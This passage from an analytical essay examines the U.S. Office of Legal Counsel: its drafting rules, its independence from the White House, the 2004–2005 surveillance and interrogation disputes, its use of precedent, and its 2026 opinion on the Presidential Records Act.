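Barron connected the new rule on drafts to the Office's independence. An agency that reads a draft rejecting its plan can contest the answer before anyone signs it. But without a draft, the people who know the program best may not see a factual mistake until the opinion is final. Barron tried to limit that risk by letting the Office share part of its analysis, or occasionally a whole draft, mainly to check the facts.

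He also told the Office to keep the Attorney General's office and the White House Counsel informed of its work. The White House may therefore learn what an opinion is likely to conclude without seeing any of its text, so the rule probably protects the Office more from agencies than from the President's staff.

Barron was also readier than Bradbury to publish, and set a presumption in favor of releasing significant opinions.

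### Whether the 2010 memorandum is still in force

The 2010 text probably still applies. On June 9, 2022, Christopher Schroeder, then head of the Office, added a paragraph to it about requests for government records under the Freedom of Information Act. In 2016, Congress had narrowed the grounds for refusing such requests, and Schroeder committed the Office to the new rule and to the Attorney General's 2022 guidelines on applying it. He did not change the drafting and review steps, which suggests that the Office still considered them current.

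In October 2025 a federal appeals court treated the memorandum as the Office's present practice when Judge Pan (2025), in *Campaign for Accountability v. DOJ*, described it as setting out the "ordinary process" for formal opinions. Her description came from facts that the Justice Department and its opponent had agreed on by 2024, so it is weak evidence of what the Office has done since President Trump returned in January 2025. But Shaub still treated the memorandum as the current standard in May 2026. The Office's web page for the memorandum, last updated in August 2024, has no notice of a replacement, and the list of new items on the Justice Department's page for the Office, which ran to November 5, 2026, didn't show one.

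None of this rules out a quiet change. The memorandum is an internal instruction, and a new head could replace it with another one.

The Office's practice has departed from the text in at least one respect. The memorandum requires a promise to follow the Office's answer only from agencies whose heads the President cannot dismiss at will, but Pan notes that the Office told the court it requires the promise from all executive agencies. If so, Labor would have to promise before it learned the answer.

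### No penalty, and no procedure for an e-mail

Neither Bradbury nor Barron specified what happens to a lawyer who skips a step, or made an opinion's authority depend on following the steps. If nobody gave the database opinion a second read, Labor and Treasury would still be expected to follow it, and they might never learn that the review was skipped.

A more common problem is advice that skips the steps entirely. Suppose Labor's lawyer telephones the Office, describes the plan and gets an answer that afternoon. Under Barron's text, that answer is controlling, and the government has argued in court that the Office's view typically binds even when given informally. Yet Clarke and Epps know of no guidance on what counts as informal advice or how the Office should produce it, and they find this absence "slightly ominous".

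Barron's general principles apply to the telephone call. The lawyer should give an honest view, consider the arguments on both sides and admit to being rushed. But the safeguards that would catch a lawyer who doesn't do this apply only to signed opinions. Treasury may never hear about the call, and no second deputy has to check the answer.

A practical reason for the gap is that agencies sometimes need an answer within hours, and an exchange of memoranda would take too long. But the Office could still adopt a short procedure for quick advice. It could require a second lawyer to listen in and someone to write a dated note of the question and the answer, which would take a few minutes.

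### How concrete should a question be?

The rule that questions should be concrete dates back to at least 1905, when Attorneys General were already refusing to answer hypothetical questions. But Clarke and Epps call it "obviously incorrect" as a description of what the Office does today. Barr's 1989 opinion and Dellinger's 1996 opinion both survey large areas of constitutional law, with no apparent connection to a particular dispute. Bradbury himself signed a similar survey of the Appointments Clause, which governs how federal officers get their jobs. All three went to the agencies' general counsels as a group.

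Even so, Bradbury criticized other lawyers for the same thing in January 2009, when he withdrew several opinions from the months after the September 11 attacks. He complained that the opinions addressed general legal issues and hypothetical scenarios instead of specific proposals. Jack Goldsmith had similarly complained that the arguments in some of the opinions were far broader than the government needed.

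Shaub raises the same objection to the 2026 opinion on presidential records. The White House was telling a court that it still preserved its records, so Shaub sees no pending decision that required the Office to judge the whole statute. He thinks almost every other published opinion addressed a specific problem. Clarke and Epps's examples suggest that he overstates how unusual the opinion was.

Still, the older surveys were meant to show hundreds of agency lawyers roughly where the constitutional limits are, because the Office can't answer each of them separately. The records opinion lacks that purpose. When a broad opinion goes only to the White House Counsel, its main effect may be to give the President permission in advance.

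The Office of Legal Counsel's August 2026 opinion, *Applicability of Executive Privilege to Presidential Communications with Private Advisers*, also went to the White House Counsel. The Office concluded only "as a general matter" that privilege can cover a private adviser's communications if they relate to official presidential decisions, involve the President or his direct advisers, and are confidential. It added that it would need more facts to judge any specific communication.

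*OLC's Strange Opinion on Private Advisers*, a critique published soon afterwards, notes that the White House had named neither an adviser nor a subject. It links the opinion to expected congressional investigations and to an American Bar Association lawsuit in which the Justice Department was already claiming this privilege over communications with one of Trump's personal lawyers. If the link to the lawsuit is right, the opinion also fits badly with the Office's general practice of avoiding questions that arise in pending litigation.

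Even if the Office followed its timing rules perfectly, they might not make sense together. The Office wants to hear a question before the government acts, so that nobody has a decision to defend. Clarke and Epps point out that by this logic it should want the question even earlier, while it is still hypothetical. A lawyer asked in the abstract whether agencies may share data with contractors has little reason to prefer either answer. Once the Labor Secretary has picked a contractor and promised results by spring, the lawyer knows that a no would anger the Secretary. Clarke and Epps draw on the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule's argument that rules are fairer when the people making them can't identify the winners and losers.

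But a lawyer who knows nothing about the plan also can't foresee the effects of the answer. The database might hold either names and addresses or medical records, and a rule that seems sensible for one could be terrible for the other. Real cases can also mislead. Frederick Schauer, another legal scholar, argues that a vivid case produces bad law when it differs from most cases the rule will later cover.

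Courts wait for a concrete case because the Constitution lets them decide only actual disputes. The executive branch has no such limit, and Clarke and Epps think nobody has fully explained why it should adopt one. They do not resolve the trade-off of waiting.

Separating the facts of a plan from its stakes removes part of the difficulty. The Office needs to know what the database contains and what the contract would allow, but not what the Secretary promised. A requester could supply the facts and leave out the stakes, although this would rarely work for a famous program or a request from the White House.

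Clarke and Epps conclude that concreteness is in practice a discretionary factor, which the Office can stress when it would prefer not to answer. That can be prudent, but it also lets the Office choose its questions for political reasons. When a judge declines to decide a constitutional question, the existing situation usually continues, whereas the President can respond to the Office's refusal by going ahead without its advice or asking another lawyer. For example, when the first Trump administration withheld security aid to Ukraine, the budget office's general counsel handled the legal question.

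### The interrogation opinions of May 2005

In May 2005 Bradbury signed three opinions for the CIA on its interrogation program, and they show how the rules on concreteness and past conduct can conflict. In two, dated May 10, he concluded that a list of methods, including waterboarding, did not violate the torture statute, whether interrogators used them singly or in combination. In the third, dated May 30, he concluded that the program did not violate the United States' treaty obligation to prevent cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment.

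James Comey, then Deputy Attorney General, objected that the opinion on combined methods was too general because it dealt with a "prototypical" interrogation. *Steven Bradbury* (2010), a post on the blog Emptywheel, quotes his leaked e-mails. Comey wanted the Office to write about one real detainee whom the CIA had already interrogated. According to Comey, the Office refused because it didn't give retrospective advice. He replied that it had advised orally on that man's treatment at the time and would only be confirming the advice in writing, as it often did.

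Bradbury signed the opinion on May 10 and six days later sent his lawyers the memorandum warning against broad opinions and judgments on past conduct. The rules had not yet been written down when he signed, but he presented them as longstanding, so it is fair to hold him to them.

The Emptywheel post accuses Bradbury of breaking both. The charge of generality is the stronger one, although an opinion on a fixed list of methods is much narrower than a survey of the law of torture. The effects of combined methods depend on a person's health and the length of the interrogation, and a "prototypical" detainee doesn't come with those facts. The charge of retrospection is weaker, since Bradbury had refused to write about the man's case. His memorandum also makes an exception for opinions that confirm past advice, which would have covered what Comey was asking for.

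Bradbury had a respectable reason to refuse. An opinion about a man whom interrogators had already treated this way would have been an extreme case of lock-in, because finding the treatment illegal could have exposed them to prosecution. But making the detainee hypothetical didn't remove that pressure, because the Office knew that the CIA had used the methods, and its lawyers could work out what finding them illegal would mean for the people involved. The change made the lawyers very little more impartial and deprived them of the detail that a real case provides.

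The evidence for this dispute is one-sided because it comes from Comey's own account, but it does show one advantage of the practice that Barron later cut back. Under the 2005 memorandum, draft opinions generally went to the Deputy Attorney General's office for comment, so someone in Comey's position could object before the Office committed itself. Bradbury still had the final decision, and he signed the opinion.

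## What independence means for lawyers the President can remove

Steven Bradbury, who signed the May 2005 interrogation opinions, was an appointee whom President Bush could dismiss at any time. The same is true of every head of the Office, including those who have promised independent advice.

Whether the Office is independent depends on what the word means. It can mean that the lawyers work out for themselves what the law requires, that nobody pressures them while they do so, or that nobody can dismiss them for their answer. A federal judge has all three kinds of independence. She holds her post for life, and a party to a case may not call her privately to argue for a ruling.

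The Office claims independent judgment, but its political appointees have no job security. Its freedom from pressure depends on who is asking. When agencies disagree, each normally sees the other's arguments, and the Office ordinarily keeps its drafts to itself. The White House has easier access to the Office. *Lost Inside the Beltway* (Ackerman 2011) describes long telephone calls in the 1990s in which Elena Kagan, then a White House lawyer and now a Supreme Court Justice, tried to change the mind of Walter Dellinger, then head of the Office, about legal questions.

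A White House lawyer who telephones the Office with a good argument does nothing wrong and may improve the opinion. But Bruce Ackerman, a Yale law professor, asks what would stop a more aggressive lawyer from using the same calls to browbeat the Office. No other agency hears the calls, and the White House never has to put its argument in writing, where someone could check it. Trevor Morrison, a legal scholar, defends the Office against most of Ackerman's criticisms but concedes that the calls can add to the pressure.

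### What the lawyers have instead of tenure

Career staff are one source of resistance, because they expect to outlast the President and remember what the Office told earlier Presidents, but there are few of them. According to Ackerman, until Jimmy Carter's presidency only the head of the Office and one deputy were political appointees, and most of the rest were long-serving government lawyers. By 2011, appointees generally held all the leading posts, most attorney-advisers left within two or three years, and only two or three senior counsel stayed to pass down the Office's traditions. Some of today's deputies are career officials, so the balance may have shifted back a little.

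Career lawyers don't always say no to the President. In January 2017, one of them concluded that President Trump could give his son-in-law, Jared Kushner, a White House job despite the federal law against nepotism, according to a news report republished by the Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group. Career lawyers' main advantage is that outsiders have less reason to think they wanted a particular answer. But they are easier to remove than they once seemed. Bloomberg Government's *How Trump's Justice Department Departed from Tradition in 2025* (2025) lists the removal of career veterans among the year's public controversies.

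Professional reputation matters to the appointees, who usually have decades of work ahead of them when they leave. But John Yoo's career shows that an appointee can lose standing with one group of lawyers and keep it with another. Morrison quoted a description of him as "a virtual pariah in the academy". Ackerman replied by counting thirty-seven opinion articles by Yoo in three national newspapers between January 2006 and May 2011.

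Secrecy can also delay the damage to a lawyer's reputation until after he has secured his next job. The Senate confirmed Jay Bybee as a federal appeals judge, a position with life tenure, in March 2003, and the press didn't publish his interrogation opinion until the following year. The President nominates judges, so a lawyer in the Office who hopes to become one has a reason to please him. In November 2026, *Trump's DOJ exodus*, by Gerstein, Green and colleagues, reported that T. Elliot Gaiser, the Office's current head, might soon leave for a judgeship in Texas if the Senate confirmed him. A nomination isn't evidence that a lawyer slanted his advice, since Presidents also promote people whose work they admire.

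The requester's own interests may protect the Office better, because a President often needs approval that Congress, the press and his own officials will believe. *The Law Presidents Make* (Renan 2017) uses this point to explain the Office's best years. After Watergate and the intelligence scandals of the 1970s, Carter and his Attorney General, Griffin Bell, wanted people to trust the presidency again. They gave more authority to a relatively detached Office, accepting that they would lose some arguments in exchange for credibility.

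Daphna Renan, a former attorney-adviser in the Office, concludes that its legal review has never been an external check on the President. In her account, the President chooses how much independence to allow, depending on what he needs. This fits the history well, and it means that independence is weakest under a President who doesn't care whether skeptics believe his lawyers.

Even a badly flawed legal approval can be useful to a President. Ackerman quotes Bush's memoir, in which he defended waterboarding by citing a "careful legal review" by Justice Department and CIA lawyers. *Lawyering the Presidency* (2021) describes a long line of skeptics who think executive branch lawyers offer little more than a "fig leaf" for what officials already want to do. It also records disagreement among former government lawyers of the same party over how far they should go to help a President. The skeptics'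 view explains Bush's use of the interrogation opinions, but it can't easily explain what happened in his administration a year before Bradbury signed them.

### The surveillance dispute of March 2004

In October 2001 Bush secretly authorized the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect communications without the court orders that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 normally required. The NSA intercepted the content of some international calls and e-mails, and gathered bulk records of who contacted whom, and when, by telephone and internet. Yoo wrote the supporting legal opinions. Bush renewed the program about every 45 days, and the Attorney General signed each renewal to certify that it was lawful.

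After Jack Goldsmith became head of the Office, he and a Justice Department colleague, Patrick Philbin, reviewed Yoo's work. They found that Yoo had not accurately described everything the NSA was doing, and they could not identify adequate legal support for part of it, especially the bulk collection of internet records.

The program was due for renewal on March 11, 2004. Attorney General John Ashcroft was seriously ill in hospital, and James Comey, the acting Attorney General, refused to sign the renewal. On the evening of March 10, White House Counsel Alberto Gonzales and the President's chief of staff, Andrew Card, went to Ashcroft's bedside to ask for his signature. Ashcroft refused and told them that Comey now held his powers. Bush renewed the program the next day anyway, with Gonzales's signature in place of the Attorney General's.

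Comey, Goldsmith, the FBI director Robert Mueller and several other officials prepared to resign. On March 12 Bush spoke privately to Comey and Mueller and agreed to bring the program into line with the Department's advice.

A later review by the inspectors general of five agencies, which the government released in redacted form in 2015, shows that the changes were real but limited. Later in March the NSA stopped collecting internet records in bulk on the President's authority, and Bush narrowed the interception of content to communications connected with al Qaeda and its affiliates. The NSA kept intercepting those communications without warrants, and Goldsmith supported this in a May 2004 opinion. The NSA also kept collecting telephone records in bulk. In July the secret court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance approved the collection of internet records under a different legal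 theory, and the NSA resumed it with some new restrictions.

Johnsen describes the hospital visit as an unsuccessful attempt to pressure Ashcroft into approving an unlawful program. But if she is right that the program was unlawful, Goldsmith's victory left much of the illegality in place. A more favorable reading is that he met the best view standard by approving what he thought the law allowed and refusing the rest. Moving the internet records to a court also had some value, even though the court met in secret and heard only from the government.

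The Office's legal conclusion didn't stop the program for even a day. Bush changed course only when he faced the resignations, which were a serious threat because the officials were senior, planned to leave together, and might have exposed the still-secret program by leaving in an election year. A junior lawyer who leaves alone has much less leverage. The American Prospect's *Garland Has Yet to De-Trumpify His Office of Legal Counsel* (2022), an opinion article, quotes one such lawyer, who quit during Trump's first term and described the Office's work as "using the law to legitimize lies". According to the article, most of the opinions it objected to were still in place a year after Trump left office.

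The threat to resign is also hard to repeat. Goldsmith left after nine months as head of the Office, and he wrote in his memoir that important people in the administration had begun to question his "fortitude for the job". Once he left, the White House could choose someone else.

### Getting around an unwelcome answer

A President who wants a particular answer rarely has to order the Office to write it, because he can appoint lawyers who already agree with him. In early 2025 the New York Times reported, in *Trump Team Tightens Control Over Government Lawyers Who Might Say No*, that Trump's allies had drawn this lesson from his first term, when even very conservative appointees had often raised legal objections. During the campaign, they said they would install more permissive gatekeepers. A lawyer chosen this way may be independent, in the sense that nobody tells him what to think, and the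 President may still be able to predict his answers.

The White House can also avoid asking the Office for a formal opinion. Renan argues that doing so has become more attractive because Congress and the courts have tried to force the release of the Office's opinions. A President who requests a formal opinion now risks creating a document that his opponents will read. He can reduce that risk by seeking informal advice, which leaves less of a written record, or avoid it by seeking none.

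The question put to the Office can also be so narrow that it leaves out the difficult part. The first travel ban is an example. On January 27, 2017, the Office approved the form and legality of an executive order suspending entry to the United States for citizens of seven countries, and Trump signed it the same day. The Knight First Amendment Institute's online catalog, *OLC Opinions*, lists the Office's memorandum and notes that the White House's Domestic Policy Council drafted the order.

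Three days later Sally Yates, the acting Attorney General, told the Department's lawyers not to defend the order. She explained that the Office had asked only whether the order was lawful on its face and properly drafted, and had not considered what the President and his supporters had said about its purpose. Those statements mattered because a neutrally worded order can still be unconstitutional if its purpose is religious discrimination, and Trump had called during his campaign for a ban on Muslims entering the country. Trump dismissed Yates that night.

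The Office's review of draft orders is normally this narrow, so the White House didn't have to trick anyone. A fuller review might also have ended in approval. A federal judge in Seattle blocked the order within a week, but in 2018 the Supreme Court upheld a revised version by five votes to four. But people could take the Office's approval to mean it had considered the religious objection when it hadn't. Few outsiders could check at first, because the Office hadn't published the memorandum. *The Office of Legal Counsel*, an article in the Albany Government Law Review, says it took a Freedom of Information Act request to get the Office's travel ban memoranda.

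A President can also take the question to other lawyers. Renan calls the modern arrangement "porous legalism", in which White House staff, agency lawyers and the Office work out a legal position together, with nobody clearly in charge. The Office usually takes part but no longer decides, particularly in national security. Obama's reliance on other lawyers over Libya in 2011 fits this description. Agency lawyers often know a technical program better than the Office does, so consulting them makes sense. But with several lawyers to choose from, a President is more likely to find one who agrees with him.

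Ackerman expects the White House Counsel to be that lawyer. Until the 1970s the job went mainly to political advisers with no legal staff. That changed when Richard Nixon's counsel, John Dean, hired a staff of five. Ackerman thinks that when a high-priority plan meets resistance, the White House will either pressure the Office to approve it or have the Counsel approve it instead. Morrison denies that the Counsel has been taking over the Office's role.

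In early 2025, Trump went further and sidelined the Office. According to *Trump Sidelines DOJ Legal Office* (2025), a blog's copy of Charlie Savage's April report in the New York Times, this let him issue legally aggressive policies faster but caused growing problems for the Justice Department's lawyers. They have to defend the policies in court, presumably without the legal groundwork the Office would have done beforehand.

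By October 2026 the administration was using the Office again, at least for some major decisions. The Washington Post, as excerpted by Political Wire, reported that the Office had affirmed some of the administration's most prominent and controversial actions, although many experts questioned their legitimacy and courts later struck some of them down. The White House may have avoided the Office while it might object, then returned once it had a head the White House trusted. Gaiser's takeover between the two reports fits that explanation. But the reports may also describe different work, since Savage wrote about a rush of new policies and the Post wrote mainly about opinions.

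### How often does the Office say no?

In 2011, Morrison counted the Office's published opinions for the White House, almost all of which should be approvals if the Office were a rubber stamp. According to Ackerman, who used the result against Morrison, only 13% of those opinions over roughly a generation gave the White House a more or less clear no.

The published opinions are a poor sample, and the missing cases could raise or lower the share of refusals. Ackerman points out that the unpublished opinions are often about national security, where he thinks the Office is more deferential. He suggests that including them would bring the share below 10%. Morrison points out that the Office sometimes talks the White House out of a plan informally, without writing an opinion. Ackerman doubts that this happens much with plans the President really wants.

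Some invented numbers show how much depends on these unknowns. Suppose the Office published 100 opinions for the White House, 13 of them refusals. Suppose it also wrote 60 secret opinions, 2 of them refusals, and stopped 30 plans with an informal no.

| What we count | Answers | Refusals | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published opinions only | 100 | 13 | 13% |
| Published and secret opinions | 160 | 15 | 9% |
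| Published opinions and informal refusals | 130 | 43 | 33% |
| All of these | 190 | 45 | 24% |

Readers can't tell from the first row alone which of the others is closest to the truth. Even the true rate would be hard to interpret, because if White House lawyers screen out the hopeless plans before asking the Office, an honest Office would approve most of the rest.

*The Partiality Norm*, a student note in the Cornell Law Review, tries to avoid this problem by comparing 123 opinions advising the President with 79 advising agencies. The Office approved the vast majority of the President's proposals but only about half of the agencies'. The gap remained whether or not there was a national crisis, and after accounting for the President's broader authority over foreign affairs.

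This is better evidence of deference than Morrison's percentage, but the two groups may still differ. When two agencies disagree about a proposal, the Office has to disappoint one of them, so even a neutral referee might approve about half of such proposals. The note's other main finding is harder to explain without deference. Among approved actions challenged in court, judges overturned the President's at a much higher rate than the agencies'. Presidential actions may attract stronger lawsuits, but we would also expect this result if the Office had been too easy on the President.

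### Should executive branch judges replace the Office?

Ackerman wants to give the executive branch's legal interpreters the job security they lack. He would replace the Office as the branch's main source of legal rulings with a "Supreme Executive Tribunal" of nine judges. The President would nominate the judges, and the Senate would confirm them, for long, staggered terms. Their rulings would bind everyone in the executive branch, including the President. Members of Congress could also bring questions to the tribunal, as Wittes (2011) notes in *Trevor Morrison on Bruce Ackerman*.

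That feature may matter more than tenure. A judge with a secure job can't rule on a plan that nobody submits, and Presidents who already avoid the Office would have more reason to avoid a tribunal they couldn't dismiss. Letting members of Congress ask for rulings would partly solve this problem, but it would do little about secret programs, because members can't ask about programs they haven't heard of.

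Morrison mainly objects that Ackerman has misdiagnosed the problem. He regards the interrogation opinions as a serious failure, but in an office with a long record of principled advice that the White House has usually accepted. He also thinks the tribunal would "utterly reconfigure our constitutional system" and that Ackerman pays too little attention to the everyday needs of government. A President choosing between several versions of a plan needs to talk to lawyers before he decides, and judges normally avoid such conversations. Morrison would prefer to improve disclosure.

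Ackerman replies that an office should be judged by how it performs under stress, as regulators test banks. He counts three outbreaks of presidential illegality in forty years: Watergate, the Iran-Contra affair and the interrogation opinions. He seems right that a good record on routine questions is weak evidence of how an office will perform in the next crisis. But his remedy, a tribunal that could overrule the President on the law, has become harder to adopt since he proposed it, because in 2020 and 2021 the Supreme Court struck down limits on the President's power to dismiss the heads of two agencies. The tribunal would probably face an even stronger constitutional challenge than those limits did.

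In *The Unfulfilled Promise of the Constitution in Executive Hands* (2005), Cornelia Pillard, a former deputy in the Office and now a federal appeals judge, argued that the Office's lawyers already imitate courts too much by relying heavily on doctrines that judges designed for themselves. Judges often defer to the executive branch because they are unelected and know less about its work. When the executive's own lawyers adopt that deference, the executive branch ends up deferring to itself, and nobody asks whether the action respects people's rights. A tribunal could make this problem worse, since its members would be even more likely to think like judges.

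Others object to protecting these lawyers from the President at all. Executive Functions' *Trump Is the Law for the Executive Branch* argues that the Constitution gives the President the duty to execute the law, and therefore to interpret it. This lets him revise the Office's answers, though Presidents rarely do. On this view, unelected lawyers whom nobody could dismiss would be taking over part of his job.

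This is a good argument against tenure but a weak one against independent judgment. If the lawyers give their honest view and the President overrules it, voters who learn of it can hold him responsible. But if the lawyers change their opinion in advance to suit him, he can say that he only followed legal advice.

Defenders of the present system let the President favor one general approach to the Constitution over others. Ackerman argues that a future White House could therefore order the Office to adopt Yoo's approach to presidential power, and the lawyers would have trouble explaining why they should refuse. Even if they applied that approach honestly, they would rarely tell the President no, because it almost always favors the President.

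Some smaller changes would avoid the constitutional problem. The White House could submit its legal arguments to the Office in writing, as agencies do, and the Attorney General could return more of the deputies' posts to career lawyers, closer to the arrangement before Carter. Neither change would stop a President from dismissing the head of the Office or seeking advice elsewhere, but a written request would show what the White House had asked and whether it had left out the difficult part of the question.

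## How far the Office follows its own precedents

A new President can pick new leaders for the Office, but those leaders inherit the opinions their predecessors signed. If they felt free to ignore those opinions, every change of party could change what the government's lawyers think the law permits. Under the 2010 memorandum, which Shaub quotes, the Office's lawyers should "consider and ordinarily give great weight" to past opinions of the Office and of Attorneys General. They should not depart from one lightly, especially if it directly decided the question they now face. They may still reconsider and withdraw an opinion in an appropriate case.

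Courts follow precedent more strictly in some ways. A trial judge has to apply a Supreme Court decision even if she is sure it is wrong. The Supreme Court can overrule its own decisions, but it usually first considers how well the decision was reasoned, who has relied on it and what has changed since. The Office's norm is closest to that practice, but it is easier to avoid. The White House can ask the Office to reconsider an opinion at any time, and perhaps nobody will defend it, whereas the Court can reconsider a precedent only when a lawsuit raises the question, and someone in the lawsuit will normally defend the old rule.

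The Solicitor General's office, which argues the government's cases in the Supreme Court, also has to decide how far to stand by its old positions. Dreeben (2021), in *Stare Decisis in the Office of the Solicitor General*, argues that the office should often tell the Court what it now believes is right, even if it said something different before. This makes sense for an advocate, because the justices will decide for themselves and can ask why the government changed its position. When the Office of Legal Counsel changes its position, agencies usually act on the new answer without a judge reviewing it.

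### How often the Office overrules itself

In 2010 Trevor Morrison, the legal scholar who defended the Office against Ackerman, published a study of how the Office uses precedent. Columbia Law School's *The Role of Precedent in the Office of Legal Counsel* (2010) describes the study as a systematic look at a question that scholars had mostly asked about courts. Morrison examined the Office's published opinions, which begin in 1977, and found that the Office seldom overruled an earlier one.

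A low rate of overruling is weaker evidence that the Office follows its precedents than it may seem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Office publishes 1,000 opinions and overrules an earlier opinion in 30 of them, or 3%. Most of the 1,000 will address new questions, where there is nothing to overrule. If an earlier opinion blocked what the requester wanted in only 60 cases, the Office overruled the earlier opinion in half of them.

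Any count of published opinions also leaves out secret reversals and cases in which the Office kept an old opinion in name but read it so narrowly that it no longer mattered. But it leaves out cases where the norm worked, too, because an agency lawyer who finds an old opinion against her plan may drop the plan without asking the Office.

### Why follow an opinion that may be wrong?

Agencies need the Office's advice to be stable. An agency that has spent two years building a program on that advice will want to know that the advice will still hold after the lawyer who gave it leaves.

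Precedent also makes the Office more credible. An agency that loses an argument can see that the Office gave the same answer under a President of the other party, which is good evidence that politics didn't decide it. It also helps the Office's lawyers, who have no job security. They can more easily refuse the White House if they can point to an opinion from ten years ago than if they have only their own authority. And a head of the Office who throws out his predecessors' opinions gives his successors an excuse to do the same to his.

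A lawyer who follows an earlier opinion she thinks is mistaken seems to be breaking the best view standard. Morrison (2011) responds that the Office gives *its* best view, as an executive branch office that attaches particular weight to its own past opinions. That seems right, since judges also treat precedent as part of the law, but it leaves open how much weight a bad opinion deserves.

How much weight an old opinion deserves depends partly on whether the lawyers who later agreed with it worked through the question themselves. Suppose a clause has two possible readings, equally likely at the outset, and five lawyers over fifty years choose the same one, each of whom gets such questions right 70% of the time. If they worked independently, the odds that they are right are (7/3)^5, or about 69 to 1, a probability of nearly 99%. If the last four just cited the first, the probability is still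 70%.

A similar issue reached the Supreme Court in 2014. The Constitution lets the President fill vacancies without the Senate's consent during a "recess", and the justices had to decide whether this includes a break in the middle of a session. One Attorney General had said no in 1901, and another had said yes in 1921. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the majority, cited memoranda giving the 1921 answer to Eisenhower and to every President since Carter. Justice Antonin Scalia replied that these later approvals rested "more on precedent than on independent examination". Blackman (2014), in *The Value of OLC Opinions That Cite Precedent*, thought Scalia's remark might be the clearest statement by a judge of what such opinions are worth. The Court adopted the 1921 answer by five votes to four, so the long line of advice apparently still had some influence.

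People who rely on a settled answer may have good reason to want it kept even if nobody has rechecked it. If the Office follows an old opinion because people rely on it, the Office should say so and not present the repetition as proof that the opinion was right.

Another objection is that the norm can be undemocratic, because lawyers appointed by the person a new President defeated may have already ruled out his plans. The reply is that the norm only slows him down. His own appointees can reconsider an earlier opinion if they explain why, and the President or the Attorney General can overrule it openly and take responsibility.

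The most worrying objection is that executive precedent may steadily expand presidential power. Presidents ask about things they want to do. The Office writes up many of its approvals, but it may deliver a refusal by telephone. Courts rarely correct the approvals, and the Office builds on them in later opinions. Morrison acknowledges a "generally pro-executive tenor" in the Office's opinions, although he thinks this is consistent with the best view standard.

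In the Office's defense, some of its precedents restrain Presidents. But those precedents protect the public only if the Office follows them when a President wants it to abandon them.

### Prisoners and monuments

Two recent reversals show how different the reasons for abandoning a precedent can be.

In 2020 Congress let the Bureau of Prisons place prisoners in home confinement for longer than usual during the COVID-19 emergency. Normally a prisoner could serve only the last six months of a sentence at home, or the last tenth if that was shorter. On January 15, 2021, five days before President Trump left office, the Office concluded that when the emergency ended, the Bureau would have to bring back everyone who didn't qualify under the normal limit. Thousands of people faced a return to prison.

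Attorney General Merrick Garland asked the Office to reconsider, and in December 2021 it reversed itself. It reasoned that Congress had limited when the Bureau could extend home confinement, but hadn't required the Bureau to end extensions already granted. The Office added that even if the statute was unclear, the Bureau's reading was reasonable and courts should defer to it.

The other reversal involved a much older opinion. The Antiquities Act of 1906 lets the President declare national monuments on federal land. In 1938 Attorney General Homer Cummings advised Franklin Roosevelt that the Act did not let a President abolish one. The Office rejected that opinion in May 2025, when asked about two California monuments that President Biden had created in the last weeks of his term. It argued mainly that Presidents had often shrunk monuments, a practice Cummings had accepted as lawful, and that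 a President who can remove most of a monument's land because it doesn't need protection can remove the rest for the same reason.

Both opinions rest on at least arguable readings of a statute, but overturning the 1938 opinion disturbed much more. The January 2021 opinion was eleven months old and the Bureau had not yet sent anyone back to prison under it, so hardly anyone had relied on it, though people feared being sent back. The 1938 opinion had lasted 87 years under Presidents of both parties. For most of that time, Congress had managed public land on the understanding that a monument was permanent unless Congress said otherwise, and no President had abolished one by proclamation.

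Under a norm of giving precedent great weight, the Office should need more than a different reading of the statute to discard an opinion from 1938, though that would be a decent reason to discard one from last January. This holds even though age doesn't make an opinion right and Cummings's distinction between shrinking and abolishing is awkward.

In both cases the reversal came after a change of party and gave the new administration the freedom it wanted. Reversals within a single administration are more reassuring because they are harder to explain by politics. Goldsmith withdrew the interrogation opinion while Bush was President, and Bradbury withdrew several more of the administration's opinions in its last days. These withdrawals also show that the Office sometimes gives up claims of presidential power.

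### The Presidential Records Act opinion

The Office went further on April 1, 2026, when it answered the White House Counsel's question about whether the Presidential Records Act was constitutional. It rejected both its own earlier advice and a Supreme Court decision.

The Act, passed after Watergate, requires a President to document his official decisions and preserve the records, which belong to the United States. He controls them while he is in office and may discard those that no longer have value, but he must first get the written views of the Archivist, who runs the National Archives. After he leaves office, the Archivist takes custody. The President can keep some kinds of records closed for up to twelve years, and can claim executive privilege even after that. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), President Carter raised no constitutional objection when he signed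 the Act, and praised its procedure for resolving constitutional disputes over the release of records.

In the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of the Presidential Records Act* (2026), T. Elliot Gaiser concluded that the whole Act is void. He starts from the undisputed rule that Congress can pass a law only if the Constitution gives it the power to do so. He then considers the powers that might support the Act and rejects each one.

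Congress has an implied power to investigate because it needs information to legislate. Gaiser argues that the Act fails the test in *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), where the Supreme Court limited congressional subpoenas for President Trump's financial papers. Under that test, Congress needs a real legislative purpose, must show that it can't get the information elsewhere, may ask for no more than it reasonably needs, and must not burden the President too much. Gaiser says that Congress named no planned legislation that required these records, that it could often ask the agencies instead, and that the Act covers practically every official record a President creates. He adds that compliance takes up White House lawyers' time, and that advisers may be less candid if they expect the public to read their advice.

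He then rejects the idea that Congress can require Presidents to preserve records in case they prove useful. In his view, this would assume that Presidents will destroy papers in bad faith, when the law presumes that officials do their duty. He argues that Congress can regulate the records of agencies it created, but it did not create the presidency. Congress pays for the White House's paper and computers, but if that gave it power over the records, it could also claim the private papers of Supreme Court justices.

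That leaves Congress's power to pass laws "necessary and proper" for carrying out the other branches' powers. Gaiser addresses this in two paragraphs, reasoning that a law that burdens the President, when it ought to help him, cannot be necessary or proper for carrying out the President's own powers.

Much of the opinion covers the history of presidential papers, which Presidents treated as private property for nearly two centuries. George Washington's cabinet agreed in 1792 that he could withhold papers from Congress if releasing them would harm the public, and Congress later paid large sums to buy former Presidents' papers. Gaiser infers that Congress and the Presidents had settled the matter by long practice, and that Congress had no right to change it in 1978.

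### The Supreme Court's decision and the Office's advice of 1978

Gaiser's biggest obstacle was *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977). After Richard Nixon resigned, he made an agreement that would have allowed him to order the destruction of White House tapes. Congress passed a law placing his records, about 42 million pages and 880 tapes, in government custody, and Nixon sued. The Supreme Court upheld the law, finding that it did not unduly disrupt the executive branch, because an executive official would keep the records and the President could still claim privilege.

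Gaiser first argues that the decision doesn't cover the 1978 Act, because the earlier law concerned one President, in a scandal, who might have destroyed evidence, while the 1978 Act covers every President forever. He also points out that Nixon never argued that Congress lacked the power to pass the earlier law, so the justices didn't need to decide that question.

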